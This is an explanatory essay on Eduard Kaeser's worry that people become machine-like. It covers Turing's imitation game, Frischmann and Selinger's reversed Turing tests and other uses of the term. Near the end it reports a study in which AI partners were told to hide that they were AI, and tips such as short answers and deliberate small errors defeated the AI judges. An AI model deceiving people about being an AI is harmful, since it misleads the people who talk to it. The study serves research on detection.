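# Eduard Kaeser on humans becoming machine-like and the reversed Turing test

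## Who is Eduard Kaeser, and what is his claim about humans and machines?

Eduard Kaeser is a Swiss physicist, philosopher and essayist, born in Bern in 1948, who has written for more than two decades about how people live with machines. His work raises the thesis that people are fitting their habits, their language and their picture of themselves to the machines around them, and that this is a greater danger than the more familiar worry about artificial intelligence (AI), that machines will come to think, feel or act as humans do. A reversed Turing test illustrates the thesis. Alan Turing proposed the original test in 1950 to judge whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. The reversed version tests whether an observer can still tell a human's behaviour from a machine's.

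### Career and writings

According to *CV Eduard Kaeser*, Kaeser studied theoretical physics and then the history of science and philosophy at the University of Bern, and took a doctorate in philosophy from the science faculty. He also wrote a Habilitation thesis, the second dissertation that German-speaking universities traditionally expect of future professors, but his supervisor died and he never submitted it. The thesis was titled *Der Fremde, das Tier, der Automat* ("The Stranger, the Animal, the Automaton"), and part of it went into his 2015 book *Artfremde Subjekte* ("Subjects of Another Kind").

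Kaeser taught physics and mathematics at a Gymnasium, an academic secondary school, until 2012, and some of his observations about people and computers come from his pupils. While teaching, he also wrote for newspapers, including the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* (NZZ), *Die Zeit* and the *Wochenzeitung*. He describes his more recent interest as anthropology in the age of the artificial, using "anthropology" in the German philosophical sense of inquiry into what a human being is, rather than fieldwork among particular peoples. The title of his NZZ column series, "Conditio techno-humana", plays on the Latin for "the human condition". The cogito foundation (2018), based in the Swiss town of Wollerau, honoured him for his ideas on the human condition in a technical world.

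His books on the subject include *Der Körper im Zeitalter seiner Entbehrlichkeit* ("The Body in the Age of Its Dispensability", 2007), *Der Mensch im Technozän* ("The Human Being in the Technocene", 2018) and *Künstliche Intelligenz und smarte Maschinen* ("Artificial Intelligence and Smart Machines", 2025). He has also written books on boredom, multiculturalism and popular science. In the NZZ he published "Der Mensch als Maschine" ("The Human Being as Machine") on 20 August 2011, "Alan Turing und seine gefährliche Idee" ("Alan Turing and His Dangerous Idea") on 20 October 2012 and "Auf der Schwelle zum «Maschinozän»" ("On the Threshold of the 'Machinocene'") on 22 June 2017. He has therefore written on the subject since at least 2007, but his conclusions can't be inferred from the titles alone. "The Human Being as Machine", for example, could be the title of an attack on the comparison or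 a defence of it.

He has kept writing since. A collection reviewed in the German magazine die Drei (2023) includes Kaeser's piece on why AI systems are incomprehensible. In *Civilization*, a March 2026 post on his blog, Kaeser (2026) defended universal principles in response to a speech by the American secretary of state Marco Rubio. The same month, the NZZ printed his essay on gene technology in China.

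### Turing's imitation game

Turing's paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" is one of the most frequently cited in modern philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*. Turing wanted to avoid the question of whether machines can think, which raises the question of what thinking is, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to work out which of them is the woman. The woman tries to help by answering honestly, while the man tries to mislead. She can write that she is the woman, but he can write the same. Then a machine takes the man's place, and the criterion is whether the interrogator decides wrongly as often as before. Later accounts usually drop the man and the woman. Hutmacher and Wendt (2026), in *Von Menschen und Maschinen*, describe the test as checking whether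 a machine can imitate human intelligence or communication so well that a person talking to it cannot say for certain whether it is a machine.

### The claim and its three parts

In Turing's game, a machine is judged by how close it comes to a human respondent. The thesis about adaptation to the machine is that the humans used for comparison are themselves changing. In its strongest form, the thesis is that machines shape the people who live with them so thoroughly that people adopt the machines' standards and start to judge a life by how well it functions. On this view, the adaptation deserves more fear than a machine with a self, because the adaptation is already under way and a machine with a self is a fantasy. The thesis combines a descriptive claim, a value judgement and a comparison of risks, and a reader can accept the description without accepting the rest.

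The descriptive part of Kaeser's claim is the easiest to find in his own words. "But the tool that I use transforms me too," Kaeser (2004) writes in *Autonome Artefakte*, an essay in the German sociology journal *Soziale Welt*. He calls the result interference, a new pattern of behaviour that a person and a device form together and that neither had alone. This is a mild claim by itself, and Kaeser says that it is nothing new, since tools have belonged to the changeable nature of human beings from the hand axe to the computer. If people have always changed to suit their tools, change alone is no cause for alarm, so there must be another reason for the alarm.

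Kaeser wants a critical view of technology, one that starts from the human body, to protect us from understanding the good life only as good functioning. A device functions well when it does what its designers intended, but a human life has no such specification, and judging it by one leaves out whatever the specification does not list. Kaeser takes the psychology of this from the philosopher Günther Anders, whose book *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of the Human Being") appeared in the 1950s. Anders wrote of "Promethean shame", the condition of people who see themselves as one device among others, and a defective one, and of people "deserting" to the camp of the devices. Kaeser also cites the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who said that by taking up new techniques we turn ourselves into their servomechanisms, the parts of a control system that follow its signal. Kaeser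 concedes that readers may find this way of talking forced.

Kaeser grants that devices outdo us in many respects and that they strengthen, refine and extend human abilities, so he is not condemning technology as a whole. He thinks the relation between people and machines is fundamentally ambiguous, beginning with how bodies handle things, and that the usual weighing of benefits against risks comes too late to catch this. The harm he has in mind can therefore occur even as people become more capable. A person could write faster, calculate better and travel further, and still have lost the ability to say what any of it was for. This makes the harm hard to measure, and evidence of improved performance does not refute him.

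Kaeser raises the same concern in two 2026 texts that are not about computers. In "Wissenschaft made in China" ("Science Made in China"), which the NZZ printed on 6 March, he discusses He Jiankui, the Chinese biophysicist whose team altered the genomes of human embryos to make them immune to HIV. Kaeser objects to what he calls a designer's standpoint, which aims to improve people rather than heal them. He sees a seductive idea behind it, "the instrumentalisation of the human being in the laboratory of society". In a blog post of 4 February, "Die Rückkehr zur Horde" ("The Return to the Horde"), he takes up Immanuel Kant's distinction between the value of a thing and the dignity of a person, and says that people can be treated as things whose worth is mostly a market price. In both texts Kaeser blames ambitious science and the profit motive, not machines that retrain their users, so they show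 what he counts as harm but not that adapting to machines causes it.

When he lays out the programme of *Autonome Artefakte*, Kaeser does not say whether people becoming machine-like is a greater risk than machines becoming human. He comes nearest to comparing them when he describes the challenge posed by autonomous machines. If we manage to reproduce in artificial systems whatever makes us human, he asks, what is so unique and splendid about human beings? He calls this the truly deep challenge, because it leaves humans having to prove their excellence against the device. He is ranking questions rather than risks, but he does shift the concern from the robot's abilities to the human self-image, as his thesis requires.

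Kaeser says less about the rival danger. He reports the visions of machines that replicate and push humanity aside, and quotes the economist Wassily Leontief's comparison with horses, which no one treated better once tractors had replaced them. He then sets aside these "fantasies of the future", whatever one may think of them, and turns to the softening boundary between people and artefacts. He objects to the "vulgar determinism" of writers who declare the development unstoppable. But writers can be overconfident that a development is inevitable and still describe a serious risk. Ranking the two dangers on the basis of his observations requires a further premise, that machines cannot become human in the sense people fear.

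### Against attributing consciousness to machines

In 2004 Kaeser wrote that granting a device "subjectivity" does not mean that someone could install a mysterious new module in it, a "machine self", which he called an unfulfillable dream of roboticists. In his account, the way people deal with machines has changed. They say that a device "perceives", "decides" or "knows my preferences". They play against a chess computer as they would against a partner, and find it as natural to ignore its circuits as to ignore a human opponent's neurons.

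He attributes this to an enchantment with things that move by themselves, which dates back to antiquity. His examples run from the automatic temple doors of Heron of Alexandria through medieval astronomical clocks and Baroque mechanical dolls to the electronic computer. He writes that we are far from disenchanted and live in an age of advanced "techno-animism", animism being the belief that things have souls. This account is attractive because it explains why people talk to machines as if someone were there, without supposing that anyone is. But it does not show that no one is. In the chess example, the human opponent whose neurons we ignore is conscious, so our readiness to treat something as a partner is poor evidence either for or against a mind.

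His blog post "Leben als Rechenprozess" ("Life as a Computational Process"), of 16 February 2026, takes up a related question and argues it more fully. Kaeser begins with the idealised computer that Turing described in 1936, in which a head reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. It can imitate anything we would call calculation. In the early 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann extended the idea to an automaton that reproduces itself. It needs a stock of components, building instructions on a tape, a mechanism that carries them out, and another that copies the tape and passes the copy to the offspring. The automaton copies its instructions rather than itself, much as an organism passes on its genes, and small changes in the instructions can act like mutations.

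Kaeser calls it trivial to use computers as tools for explaining life. He is wary of the more ambitious claim that life itself is computation. He concedes that the boundary between living and computational processes is blurring, but says that anyone who compares an organism with a computer underestimates the organism. Von Neumann himself thought natural organisms far more complicated than artificial automata and much less understood. Kaeser presents this as a reason for caution and expressly not as a case against the analogy. The post is also about life, not consciousness. It therefore cannot support the flat "unfulfillable" of 2004, though it does suggest why he distrusts quickly equating people with machines.

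Kaeser's 2025 book, *Künstliche Intelligenz und smarte Maschinen*, returns to the attribution of consciousness to machines. Schwabe Verlag's announcement presents it as a set of critical essays on a "new Copernican turn". Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the cosmos; smart machines, on this comparison, remove human beings from the central position from which they have traditionally understood themselves, and leave them to learn what they are in the mirror of their own artefacts. This raises the question of whether we should "naturalise" the machines, as a state naturalises a foreigner, and treat them as equals. According to Schwabe Verlag, Kaeser exposes the appeal of ascribing consciousness to machines and the fatalism of giving algorithms the last word. *Autonome Artefakte* had already criticised both, and had used the image of the machine acquiring citizenship in our way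 of life.

The criticism supports the thesis about adaptation in two ways. First, if a machine self is impossible, machines cannot literally become human, and the only remaining worry is that humans will become like machines. Second, treating devices as someone is itself a change in people, and it affects how they assign blame. Kaeser uses the example of a system failure in air traffic control, and asks whether the software developers, the heads of the computing centres, the airline's executives, the politicians who approved the arrangement, or nobody in particular must answer for the wrong "system decision". He does not accept the computer as a moral or legal subject, and remarks that courts still try the marksman and not the rifle. But he finds it hard to locate the old kind of responsibility in large technical systems.

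A machine does not need a self to be dangerous, which limits the support for the ranking. Kaeser writes that the newer technologies function and act even without a user, and his case against machine consciousness does not show that such action is safe. The ranking may hold against machines that become persons, but it has little bearing on machines that are merely powerful. He also does not want to reduce machines to tools again. He writes that the same critical view that should stop people from equating a good life with good functioning should also lead them to see something other than "mere" functioning in what devices do.

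## How does using a machine change the person who uses it?

Kaeser discusses how devices change people in his 2004 essay *Autonome Artefakte*, where he remarks that the tool transforms its user. He moves from a single person holding a pen to whole societies that can no longer do without cars and computers. Most of his steps are plausible on their own, but it is hard to tell at which step an ordinary skill becomes something to worry about.

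### Interference and habit

Kaeser thinks that when a person and a device combine, both take on new roles. He calls this "interference". The word comes from physics, where two independent trains of waves overlap to form a single new pattern, which may look like neither of the originals. Kaeser borrowed the term from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who wrote that every artefact has a script and can force a passer-by to play a part in its story. But Kaeser did not accept the theory behind it, Latour's "symmetrical" anthropology of human-thing hybrids.

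Kaeser's main example is writing. A person with a fountain pen and a person at a computer may produce the same letter, but they use their hands and bodies differently. Kaeser counts these as different interferences that define the writer differently. He makes a similar point about arithmetic. A person using a slide rule moves its parts by hand and does the calculating, while a person using an electronic calculator operates the device so that it calculates, and needs a manual to learn everything it can do.

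However, the comparison with waves can't explain lasting change, which is what Kaeser most needs it to explain. Two waves on a pond keep their shapes after they cross. If people and devices only interfered in this sense, a writer would leave the keyboard unchanged. Kaeser instead explains lasting change through habit.

Kaeser relies on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who described a woman with a long feather in her hat. Without calculating, she keeps the feather clear of anything that might break it, because she feels where it is just as we feel where our hands are. Kaeser calls this *Einleibung*, roughly "taking into the body". He finds traces of it in ordinary speech. We say "I'm driving in the nail" and leave out the hammer, because in use the hammer has become something like an extra organ. Habit of this kind is a bodily competence, distinct from both explicit knowledge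 and blind reflex. People usually cannot put it into words, so they mostly fail to notice that they have acquired it.

### Using and being used

Kaeser says that when a person uses a device, the device also uses the person. We usually call this second half of the relation dexterity, proficiency or routine, and each involves some adaptation to the device. Writing with a pen requires fine control of the fingers, a certain posture and perhaps also a frame of mind close to that of drawing and painting. Writing on a computer requires pressing keys, and the hand, once the central organ of writing, becomes peripheral, hardly more than a module for clicking. Drivers likewise have to adapt to an entire traffic system, which affects even the intimate parts of life. Kaeser suggests that "heteromobility", being moved by something else, would be a more accurate word for driving.

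Kaeser writes that radio, television, cars, mobile phones and computers use us and penetrate our motives and needs. The phrase "being used" may carry an unstated grievance. A pen has no purposes, and saying that it uses the hand only means that the hand must move in certain ways for the pen to write. Kaeser seems to know this, since he puts the verb in quotation marks when he applies it to the pen, but he drops them for the later devices. As symptoms he lists ways of thinking and speaking that adapt to the digital structure of the computer, habits of seeing and hearing that adapt to audiovisual systems, and manners that adapt to electronic communication. He cites no measurements for any of them.

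Kaeser cites the software developer Charles Petzold, who wrote in 1999 that people and computers are very different animals, and that it is unfortunately easier to persuade people to adapt to the computer's peculiarities than the other way round. For Kaeser, this confirms that designers of user-friendly technology know how pliable people are. It also suggests that people did the adapting because they were easier to change. But Petzold was writing when users had to learn commands and menus, and software that accepts ordinary speech has since taken over some of the adjusting. People may still adapt to a machine that talks fluently, but Petzold's remark no longer explains why they would.

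Kaeser draws on two older critics, Marshall McLuhan for the idea that people adapt to what they use, and Günther Anders for the idea that this can harm them. McLuhan's examples of people who have become servomechanisms are an Indian with his canoe, a cowboy with his horse and an official with his clock. The first two are hardly alarming, since nobody thinks a good rider has lost something by learning to move with the horse. Kaeser sees a version of Anders's "Promethean shame" in the temptation to treat one's own body as one artefact among others, to be tailored with cosmetics, drugs, surgery or genetic engineering.

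Learning to type wouldn't by itself make anyone ashamed of not being a computer. Kaeser comes closest to connecting machine use with that shame in a footnote on the philosopher Albert Borgmann. Borgmann described a "device paradigm", an attitude that values things for being easy to use, available and consumable. A house, a meal, a landscape or another person can count as a device if someone treats it as equipment for a purpose. If using devices all day encourages people to see everything this way, they might well end up seeing themselves this way too. Kaeser reports Borgmann's view that the attitude scatters attention and lets skills decline, but he doesn't argue that typing or driving produces it.

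### How a choice becomes a constraint

Kaeser says, with a pun in German, that people do not merely use the clock (*gebrauchen*); it becomes a custom (*Brauch*). It sets the rhythm of the day and enters the psyche. He calls such things normative devices, meaning that they redefine an activity as well as improving it. A hammer is put away when the job is done, and its proper use is a matter for the person who held it, but a clock goes on organising the day of people who are not looking at it or don't own one.

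Kaeser draws on the American political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that societies settle their disagreements both in political institutions and in steel, concrete, wires and semiconductors. Most people who own a car, a computer or a television once chose fairly freely to buy it. Kaeser says this freedom is greatest when an innovation is new. It usually disappears once the innovation has spread, because the device now determines how people work, communicate, travel and shop. People cannot do without it, even though no one forces them to own it. Kaeser therefore compares technical innovations to laws, which change the framework of public life and can fix it for generations.

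This is a good description, but it involves a different mechanism from the example of the woman with the feather, who has altered her own body's sense of space. A person who cannot manage without a car in a town built for drivers may have no driving habits and may even hate driving. She is constrained because everyone else has adapted to cars. Kaeser brings both cases under the "enculturation" of the device, the process by which a technology and a culture adapted to it grow together. The two often occur together, but they call for different remedies, because a person can try to unlearn a habit alone but cannot restore a bus route through personal discipline.

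### Workers, pilots and formats

Kaeser introduces standardised behaviour through the history of work. McLuhan called technology both an extension and a self-amputation of the human being, and Kaeser returns to the hammer to explain the connection. The hammer extends the fist, but a machine can then hold the hammer, and the hand gets a new job, such as pressing a button. In 1835 the British writer Andrew Ure openly recommended that manufacturers reduce the worker's task to vigilance and dexterity. He argued that the more skilful a worker is, the more self-willed and intractable he becomes, and the less suitable as a component of a mechanical system, which his occasional irregularities can damage.

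Unlike the account of pens and hats, Ure's argument explains why a system would reward people for behaving alike. The factory owner wants predictable components, and individual skill makes people less predictable, so the owner deliberately brings this adaptation about. Kaeser finds the same pattern in modern offices and large technical systems, where some people design automatic processes and others merely carry them out. He speaks of a social rift between active producers and experts on one side and passive consumers and citizens on the other.

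Kaeser's most detailed modern case is aviation. The first flying machines relied on the pilot's arms and legs, and they failed. Flight succeeded only when engines and aerodynamic lift replaced muscle, and the pilot withdrew to the controls, still convinced that he was flying the aircraft. Automation undermines that conviction and turns the pilot into an operator of equipment. Kaeser relies here on a field study of aircraft automation that the French sociologist Victor Scardigli published in 2001. Scardigli found that system designers believed they would in future possess the flying experience themselves and send instructions to pilots who had become their delegates on board. One interviewee told him that pilots no longer needed as much manual skill, because automatic functions and protections allowed airlines to employ people who flew with less finesse.

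But Kaeser also reports that pilots, faced with their automated doubles, began to value manual manoeuvring and personal flying experience again, as a counterweight to merely operating computers. He leaves open whether automation and the pilot's skill can be combined to the benefit of both. The pilots' testimony deserves some caution because, as Kaeser observes, their social standing depended on the skills they were defending. Even so, this is the best case in the essay, because Kaeser names a particular ability, the people who had it, and a change in the equipment that made it less necessary.

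Kaeser's idea could be extended to machine-readable formats, the menus, scores and keywords into which people must put things before a system can process them. He doesn't do this in 2004, though his calculator example comes closest, because a user who consults the manual has to work out which of the available functions fits the problem. A job applicant might likewise rewrite her working life as a set of keywords, or a patient might turn a pain into a number from one to ten. In both cases the format rewards the same kind of answer from everyone, as Ure's factory rewarded the same movements. The extension fits Kaeser's account, but it involves the body much less. The applicant doesn't need to acquire a new habit, only to know what the system accepts, and she can meet its requirements even if she thinks they are absurd.

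Kaeser continued to write about this theme. He lists among his later essays "Google oder Was Technik aus Menschen macht" ("Google, or What Technology Makes of People"), which the magazine *Merkur* published in 2009, and two pieces for the NZZ, "Der Mensch als durchsichtiges Gewohnheitstier" ("The Human Being as a Transparent Creature of Habit", 2013) and "Beherrschen uns Algorithmen wirklich?" ("Do Algorithms Really Rule Us?", 2017).

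### The off switch

Kaeser says that anyone who voices doubts about technology soon hears that they can always switch the device off. He agrees that nothing is easier, but he considers no argument more misleading, because people can't switch off the pattern of behaviour a device has produced as quickly as the device itself. In his view, people who talk about the responsible use of technology still picture a craftsman with hammer and pincers, and they mistake the on/off button for control over a way of life.

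Kaeser's test of whether a device has settled into someone's life is whether it is still somehow there, and awake, after the person has switched it off or put it aside. He gives an example from the classroom. Pupils who failed to hand in a large piece of work on time sometimes explained that their computer had crashed or that the file had vanished from the school's server. Kaeser would reply that anyone who uses new media must take precautions, such as keeping a backup diskette. To him the excuse was no better than a broken pencil point. He was surprised that the pupils felt unjustly treated. He gradually concluded that they wanted him to see them as a new kind of working unit, pupil plus computer, and to distribute the blame within that unit.

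The example also has a plainer reading. A broken pencil delays a pupil by a minute, while a crashed computer can destroy weeks of work through a fault that the pupil neither caused nor understands. A pupil whose essay had burned in a house fire would also feel that punishment was unjust, but this would not suggest that she had merged with the house. The example does show that pupils had come to depend on a device they could not control, but it is weaker evidence that they had come to see themselves differently.

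The clock example is enough to support the reply to the off-switch objection, even without the pupils. A person on holiday without a watch may still feel at noon that it is time for lunch. But the criterion only identifies how deeply using something changes a person. It doesn't show whether the change is harmful. Someone who has learned the piano still has the piano "there" when the lid is down, in the way she hears music and moves her fingers, and most people would call that an accomplishment.

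### Where skill ends and harm begins

A harder objection is that Kaeser says all skill is adaptation to a tool, so he needs a reason to fear some adaptations and not others. He can't appeal to a natural state before tools, because he agrees with the German philosopher Helmut Plessner that human beings are artificial by nature and have to lead their lives, which requires tools and culture.

Kaeser argues, in part, that devices weaken their users as they strengthen them. A microscope lets us see very small things by narrowing and flattening our view, so we lose sight of whatever lies outside the focal plane. The risk is small with simple instruments, because nobody looks at everything through a microscope, but it grows as devices take over more areas of action and decision. "The more total the strengthening, the more total the weakening," Kaeser writes. The harm therefore depends on how much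 of life runs through a device. This is a sensible idea, but he gives no way to tell how much is too much.

Kaeser accepts that people in industrial countries live in increasingly technical surroundings, but he denies that these surroundings determine what people do. In some schemes, technology advances by its own logic from tool to machine to automaton, a sequence that the German sociologist Arnold Gehlen called a law. Kaeser thinks such schemes can describe a development, but he rejects them as laws. For him, being a subject means being able to choose, and every invention presents an option. He proposes replacing the old guiding question about technology, whether we can do what we want, with the question of whether we want what we can do. If designers promise him a stroll through a virtual city in place of the real Bern or Berlin, he wants to ask first whether he wishes to be able to do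 that.

Kaeser uses walking as an example of how such a choice can open up. Until well into the nineteenth century, most Europeans walked because they had to. Trains, cars and aircraft then displaced walking from much of life and made it optional. Kaeser writes: "Precisely because we no longer have to walk, we can want to walk." He thinks telecommunication can likewise bring out the value of talking face to face. The idea is attractive and avoids nostalgia, but it fits awkwardly with what he took from Winner. Cars freed people to walk for pleasure, but they also moved workplaces and shops out of walking distance, so someone who strolls at the weekend may still be unable to walk to work.

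Another problem with the question "do we want what we can do?" is that devices have helped to form the wants of whoever answers it, since Kaeser says they penetrate our motives and needs. A thoroughly adapted person will say yes. Kaeser's safeguard is the human body, which he calls the pivot of technical development rather than its residue. However much people treat their bodies as equipment, they still live through them and cannot step outside them. Even in a technical world, people can choose to return to the body through what Borgmann calls "focal practices", such as making music, gardening, walking and eating together. But Kaeser also argues that habits settle in the body, so the body that is supposed to provide a fixed point has itself adapted to the keyboard and the clock.

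Kaeser's blog post "Ich esse keine Menschen!" ("I Don't Eat People!"), of 28 February 2026, is about tradition and human rights, but it suggests how he might respond. It discusses a comic song about a young cannibal who one day refuses his dinner. Kaeser writes that norms become ingrained in the body, and that universal principles imposed from above rarely change them. Change tends to start from below, with people who have had enough and stop. A habit can therefore provoke resistance in people before they have any theory to justify it. But he adds that reluctance isn't enough, and that people must also find reasons to which everyone could appeal. For devices, this again requires a line between the adaptations we should refuse and the ones we should welcome.

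In the 2004 essay, Kaeser comes closest to drawing such a line when he advises keeping a balance between using a device and not using it, or at least keeping some idea of what not using it would mean. This works rather well for the pilots. A pilot who can still fly by hand, or who knows what automation has taken over, has gained a tool, while one who cannot imagine flying without automation has lost something, even if every landing is perfect. By the same standard, the pen and the keyboard are both acceptable as long as the writer remembers that there is another way to write.

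This standard works badly for anything people grow up with. Fluent readers cannot look at a word in their own language without reading it, and they can barely imagine what a page looks like to someone who never learned to read. By this standard, literacy would be among the most harmful adaptations. Kaeser could reply that reading does not teach people to equate a good life with good functioning, which is the danger he set out to prevent. That seems right, but then he has to distinguish skill from harm by that danger alone, and he doesn't say how people would recognise this belief in themselves or others.

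## What would a Turing test run on humans measure?

None of the passages from Kaeser discussed so far describes a reversed Turing test, so he may mean either a procedure or a figure of speech. The law professor Brett Frischmann worked out a procedure in *Human-focused Turing tests* (2014) and offered it as the first systematic way of identifying when technologies dehumanise people. He developed it further with the philosopher Evan Selinger. In *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), they observe that critics have long accused new technologies of dehumanising people, but that the accusation goes untested because the public generally finds it alarmist.

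### Frischmann and Selinger's procedure

Turing's game assumes a line between humans and machines, and engineers have spent decades trying to get machines across it. Frischmann and Selinger instead ask when people's surroundings make them indistinguishable from machines. They keep Turing's separate rooms and typed answers, but no participant tries to deceive the judge. The humans behave as themselves, and a simple machine answers truthfully according to its program. The experimenters may tell the human participants, falsely, that they are taking part in an ordinary Turing test. The judge can be a person or another computer. A human counts as indistinguishable from a machine if the judge mistakes the human for the machine based on answers to one specified kind of question.

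These rules exclude some uninteresting ways of getting that result. People could easily seem mechanical on purpose, since anyone can imitate a car by not communicating. A machine built to imitate people could also cause confusion, but that would be the programmer's achievement and reveal nothing about the people. The rules can't exclude a bad judge, however. At the Loebner competitions, which were annual Turing tests, judges three times mistook a Shakespeare enthusiast named Cynthia Clay for a computer. At least one reasoned that no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

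When the judge takes a person for a machine, Frischmann and Selinger therefore treat the mistake as a reason for the experimenters to investigate whether that person has lost anything that matters. The computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford had complained that Turing's own test works like this too, because people would still have to argue about what passing means after a machine passed. Frischmann and Selinger consider this the best thing about Turing's test. They say that a person taken for a machine has "passed", whereas Nursing Clio's *Book Review* (2018) describes people who behave like mere machines as failing.

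### What the judge looks for

Frischmann and Selinger propose tests of arithmetic, random numbers, rationality and common sense. They include the first two mainly to show why a machine-like result needs a closer look. Most people tire and make mistakes when they calculate. A person who answers quickly and without error for ten minutes might therefore pass for a machine, even though she has a gift for arithmetic and has lost nothing. People asked for a random number every five seconds tend to avoid repeating themselves, while a computer runs a starting number through an algorithm. Someone who could generate numbers as a computer does would be odd but no less human.

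Rationality is closer to Frischmann and Selinger's concern. They mean it in the economist's sense of choosing whatever best achieves one's goals. A simple machine does this every time, while people are swayed by context, bias and the symbolic value of an act. Frischmann and Selinger imagine a judge so good at spotting these deviations that it can tell any human from any machine, and argue that people's surroundings could still cause it to err. They cite the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who reports that the theory of rational choice best fits agents with little choice, such as firms in competitive markets and subsistence farmers.

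Frischmann and Selinger's everyday example is the "I agree" button. Reading a website's terms takes time and changes nothing, so people click. They expect that a judge would take these people for machines, though they had not formally run the experiment. In *Reversing Turing*, a later essay with Selinger, Frischmann describes the same click as robotic and "arguably without common sense". But if reading the terms is a waste of time, clicking without reading them is common sense. A thoughtful person, a thoughtless person and a machine will all give the same response when only one is sensible.

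To discuss common sense, Frischmann and Selinger imagine Alice, who falls asleep in a taxi and wakes up in the wrong place. She could read the street signs or ask a passer-by, but with a smartphone she needs to do neither. When one of them posed Alice's problem on Facebook and Twitter, many people suggested an Uber. Several comments later, someone expressed surprise that nobody had suggested asking for help. Frischmann and Selinger argue that people develop common-sense solutions because they share everyday problems, and that a device that solves such a problem makes them less likely to develop their own solution. If devices solved every such problem, people would lack this part of common sense, as machines do. They admit that the argument is missing a step between replacing single solutions and replacing them all. One of their reviewers pointed out that GPS gave her the confidence to make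 journeys she would otherwise have avoided, and that situations on these journeys might develop her common sense in a different way.

The legal philosopher John Danaher found a weakness in the machine side of the comparison. In *Reverse Turing Tests* (2016), he reconstructs the method as picking a property that people associate with machines and checking whether any humans have it. He notes that such associations probably reflect shared cultural beliefs about machines. His example is Arnold Schwarzenegger, who objected to the line "I'll be back" in *The Terminator* because he thought a machine would say "I will be back". A person who matches this idea of a machine may not resemble any real machine. Danaher is therefore more cautious than Frischmann and Selinger, and says that such a person might be closer than other people to the line between humans and machines without being indistinguishable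 from a machine.

Danaher also mentions American employers who enrol their workers in a pension plan unless they opt out, and raise the contributions over time. The workers save rationally because they are too lazy to do anything else. A judge who saw only their savings would take them for careful planners, though they may never have thought about their pensions. The test therefore measures what people do but not how they came to do it. Frischmann and Selinger similarly concede that a proper test of people who follow a navigation device is probably impossible without some idea of what is going on in their minds.

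This is a serious limitation if the test is meant to serve Kaeser's purposes. He fears that people will come to understand a good life as good functioning, which is a belief about life, not a style of answering questions. Someone could hold that belief and still write letters that no judge would attribute to a machine.

### The false birthdays

Frischmann's best-known evidence began when he changed his birth date on Facebook to avoid a flood of greetings. He received them on the false date instead. Two were from close relatives, one of whom had spoken to him by phone on his real birthday.

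In *How Facebook Programmed Our Relatives*, Frischmann describes the field experiment that followed in the summer of 2017, in which eleven people changed their Facebook birthdays to randomly assigned dates. They had 10,042 friends between them, and 10.7% of these wished them a happy birthday on the wrong day. That rate was statistically indistinguishable from the rates in 2015 and 2016, when the dates were real. Hardly anyone noticed the mistake. In 27% of the messages, the sender wrote only "HBD" or "Happy Birthday", without a name. Frischmann concludes that Facebook has programmed people to send greetings automatically.

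The comparison with earlier years is good evidence that most of these greetings depend on the notification rather than memory. Calling the friends "programmed" is a stronger claim. Nearly nine in ten posted no greeting, though some of them may never have seen the prompt. A friend who never knew the date and believes Facebook is no more mechanical than one who believes a wall calendar. The relatives who knew better are more striking, but Frischmann doesn't report how many of the 1,070 had known the real date. He also doesn't compare the wording with older greetings, and people were writing little more than "Happy Birthday" on cards long before Facebook. The experiment had no judge and no machine, so it measured how readily people respond to a prompt, which is only part of what a reversed Turing test would need. A follow-up never took place because the funder withdrew after the Cambridge Analytica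 scandal over Facebook data.

### An invented example with 100 greetings

Suppose someone added the missing judge, who receives 100 birthday greetings, 50 typed by people and 50 produced by a script that picks from a few stock phrases. The judge sorts 50 of them correctly. Guessing by coin toss would also get 50 right on average, and usually between 40 and 60.

A score of 50 correct answers doesn't show that the 50 people write like a script, because a judge can reach it without mistaking any of them for one. A judge who calls every greeting human gets 50 right, as does one who calls every greeting scripted and so mistakes all 50 people for the script. The experimenter needs to know what share of the human greetings and what share of the scripted greetings the judge attributes to the script. The judge is unable to tell people from the script only if these shares are about equal, say 25 out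 of 50 each.

Suppose they are equal. An hour later, the same 50 people each describe the last time they saw the friend whose birthday it is. The script has to answer too, and now the judge gets 98 out of 100 right. The people can't have stopped being mechanical within an hour. A two-word greeting is too short to show the differences between a person and a script, and the answer to a yes-or-no question would be too. Some of the 50 may have thought fondly of their friend for a minute before typing "HBD", but the judge couldn't tell that from the message.

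Frischmann and Selinger discuss a 2014 case in which a writer for the *New York Times* became convinced that an American Express call-centre agent was a computer, and rang again to ask. Further questions revealed that the agent was in India, and American Express later confirmed that the agent was human. The writer attributed the mistake to the agent's speaking English as a second language. Frischmann and Selinger suspect that the tightly scripted job had also made the agent sound mechanical. Whatever the cause, a few questions outside the script were enough to correct the mistake.

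### Other tests with the same name

A CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") also reverses Turing's arrangement, but here a machine is the judge, and the user has to prove to it that she is human. Bucher, in *Der Turing Test und seine Varianten*, gives the typical case of a company that wants to stop a bot from opening large numbers of e-mail accounts. The original paper, cited in Nebel's *Turing-Test* (2019), is subtitled "Using hard AI problems for security". The method works only as long as people can do something that software can't, so a CAPTCHA that stops working is a sign of better software. It would show a change in people only if they began to fail puzzles that they used to solve.

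In the other common use of the phrase, researchers test whether an AI system can tell humans from AI. *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* (Müller, October 2026) describes one such study, which researchers at Paris Cité University published in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*. Seven language models, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as judges in 238 conversations. In each conversation, the judge could ask an unknown partner up to ten questions. The partner was either one of 20 members of the research group or another AI told to hide that it was an AI.

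The judges recognised an AI as an AI in only three conversations. On average, they gave AI partners an 88% probability of being human and actual humans 78%. Detailed instructions on how to seem human, such as keeping answers short and making occasional small mistakes, reduced the detection rate from 6.1% to zero. Newer models had replaced these judges by the time the study appeared and may do better. The judges behaved much like the one in the greetings example who calls everything human, so their errors are better evidence about the judges than about their partners. The 78% average is not evidence that 20 researchers in Paris had become less human than a chatbot.

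Soeffner (2023), in *Meaning–thinking–AI*, uses "reversed Turing Test" in yet another sense, for a test of theories of meaning and consciousness. He rejects a theory if software has reproduced the mind as the theory describes it without becoming conscious.

### Which side has moved?

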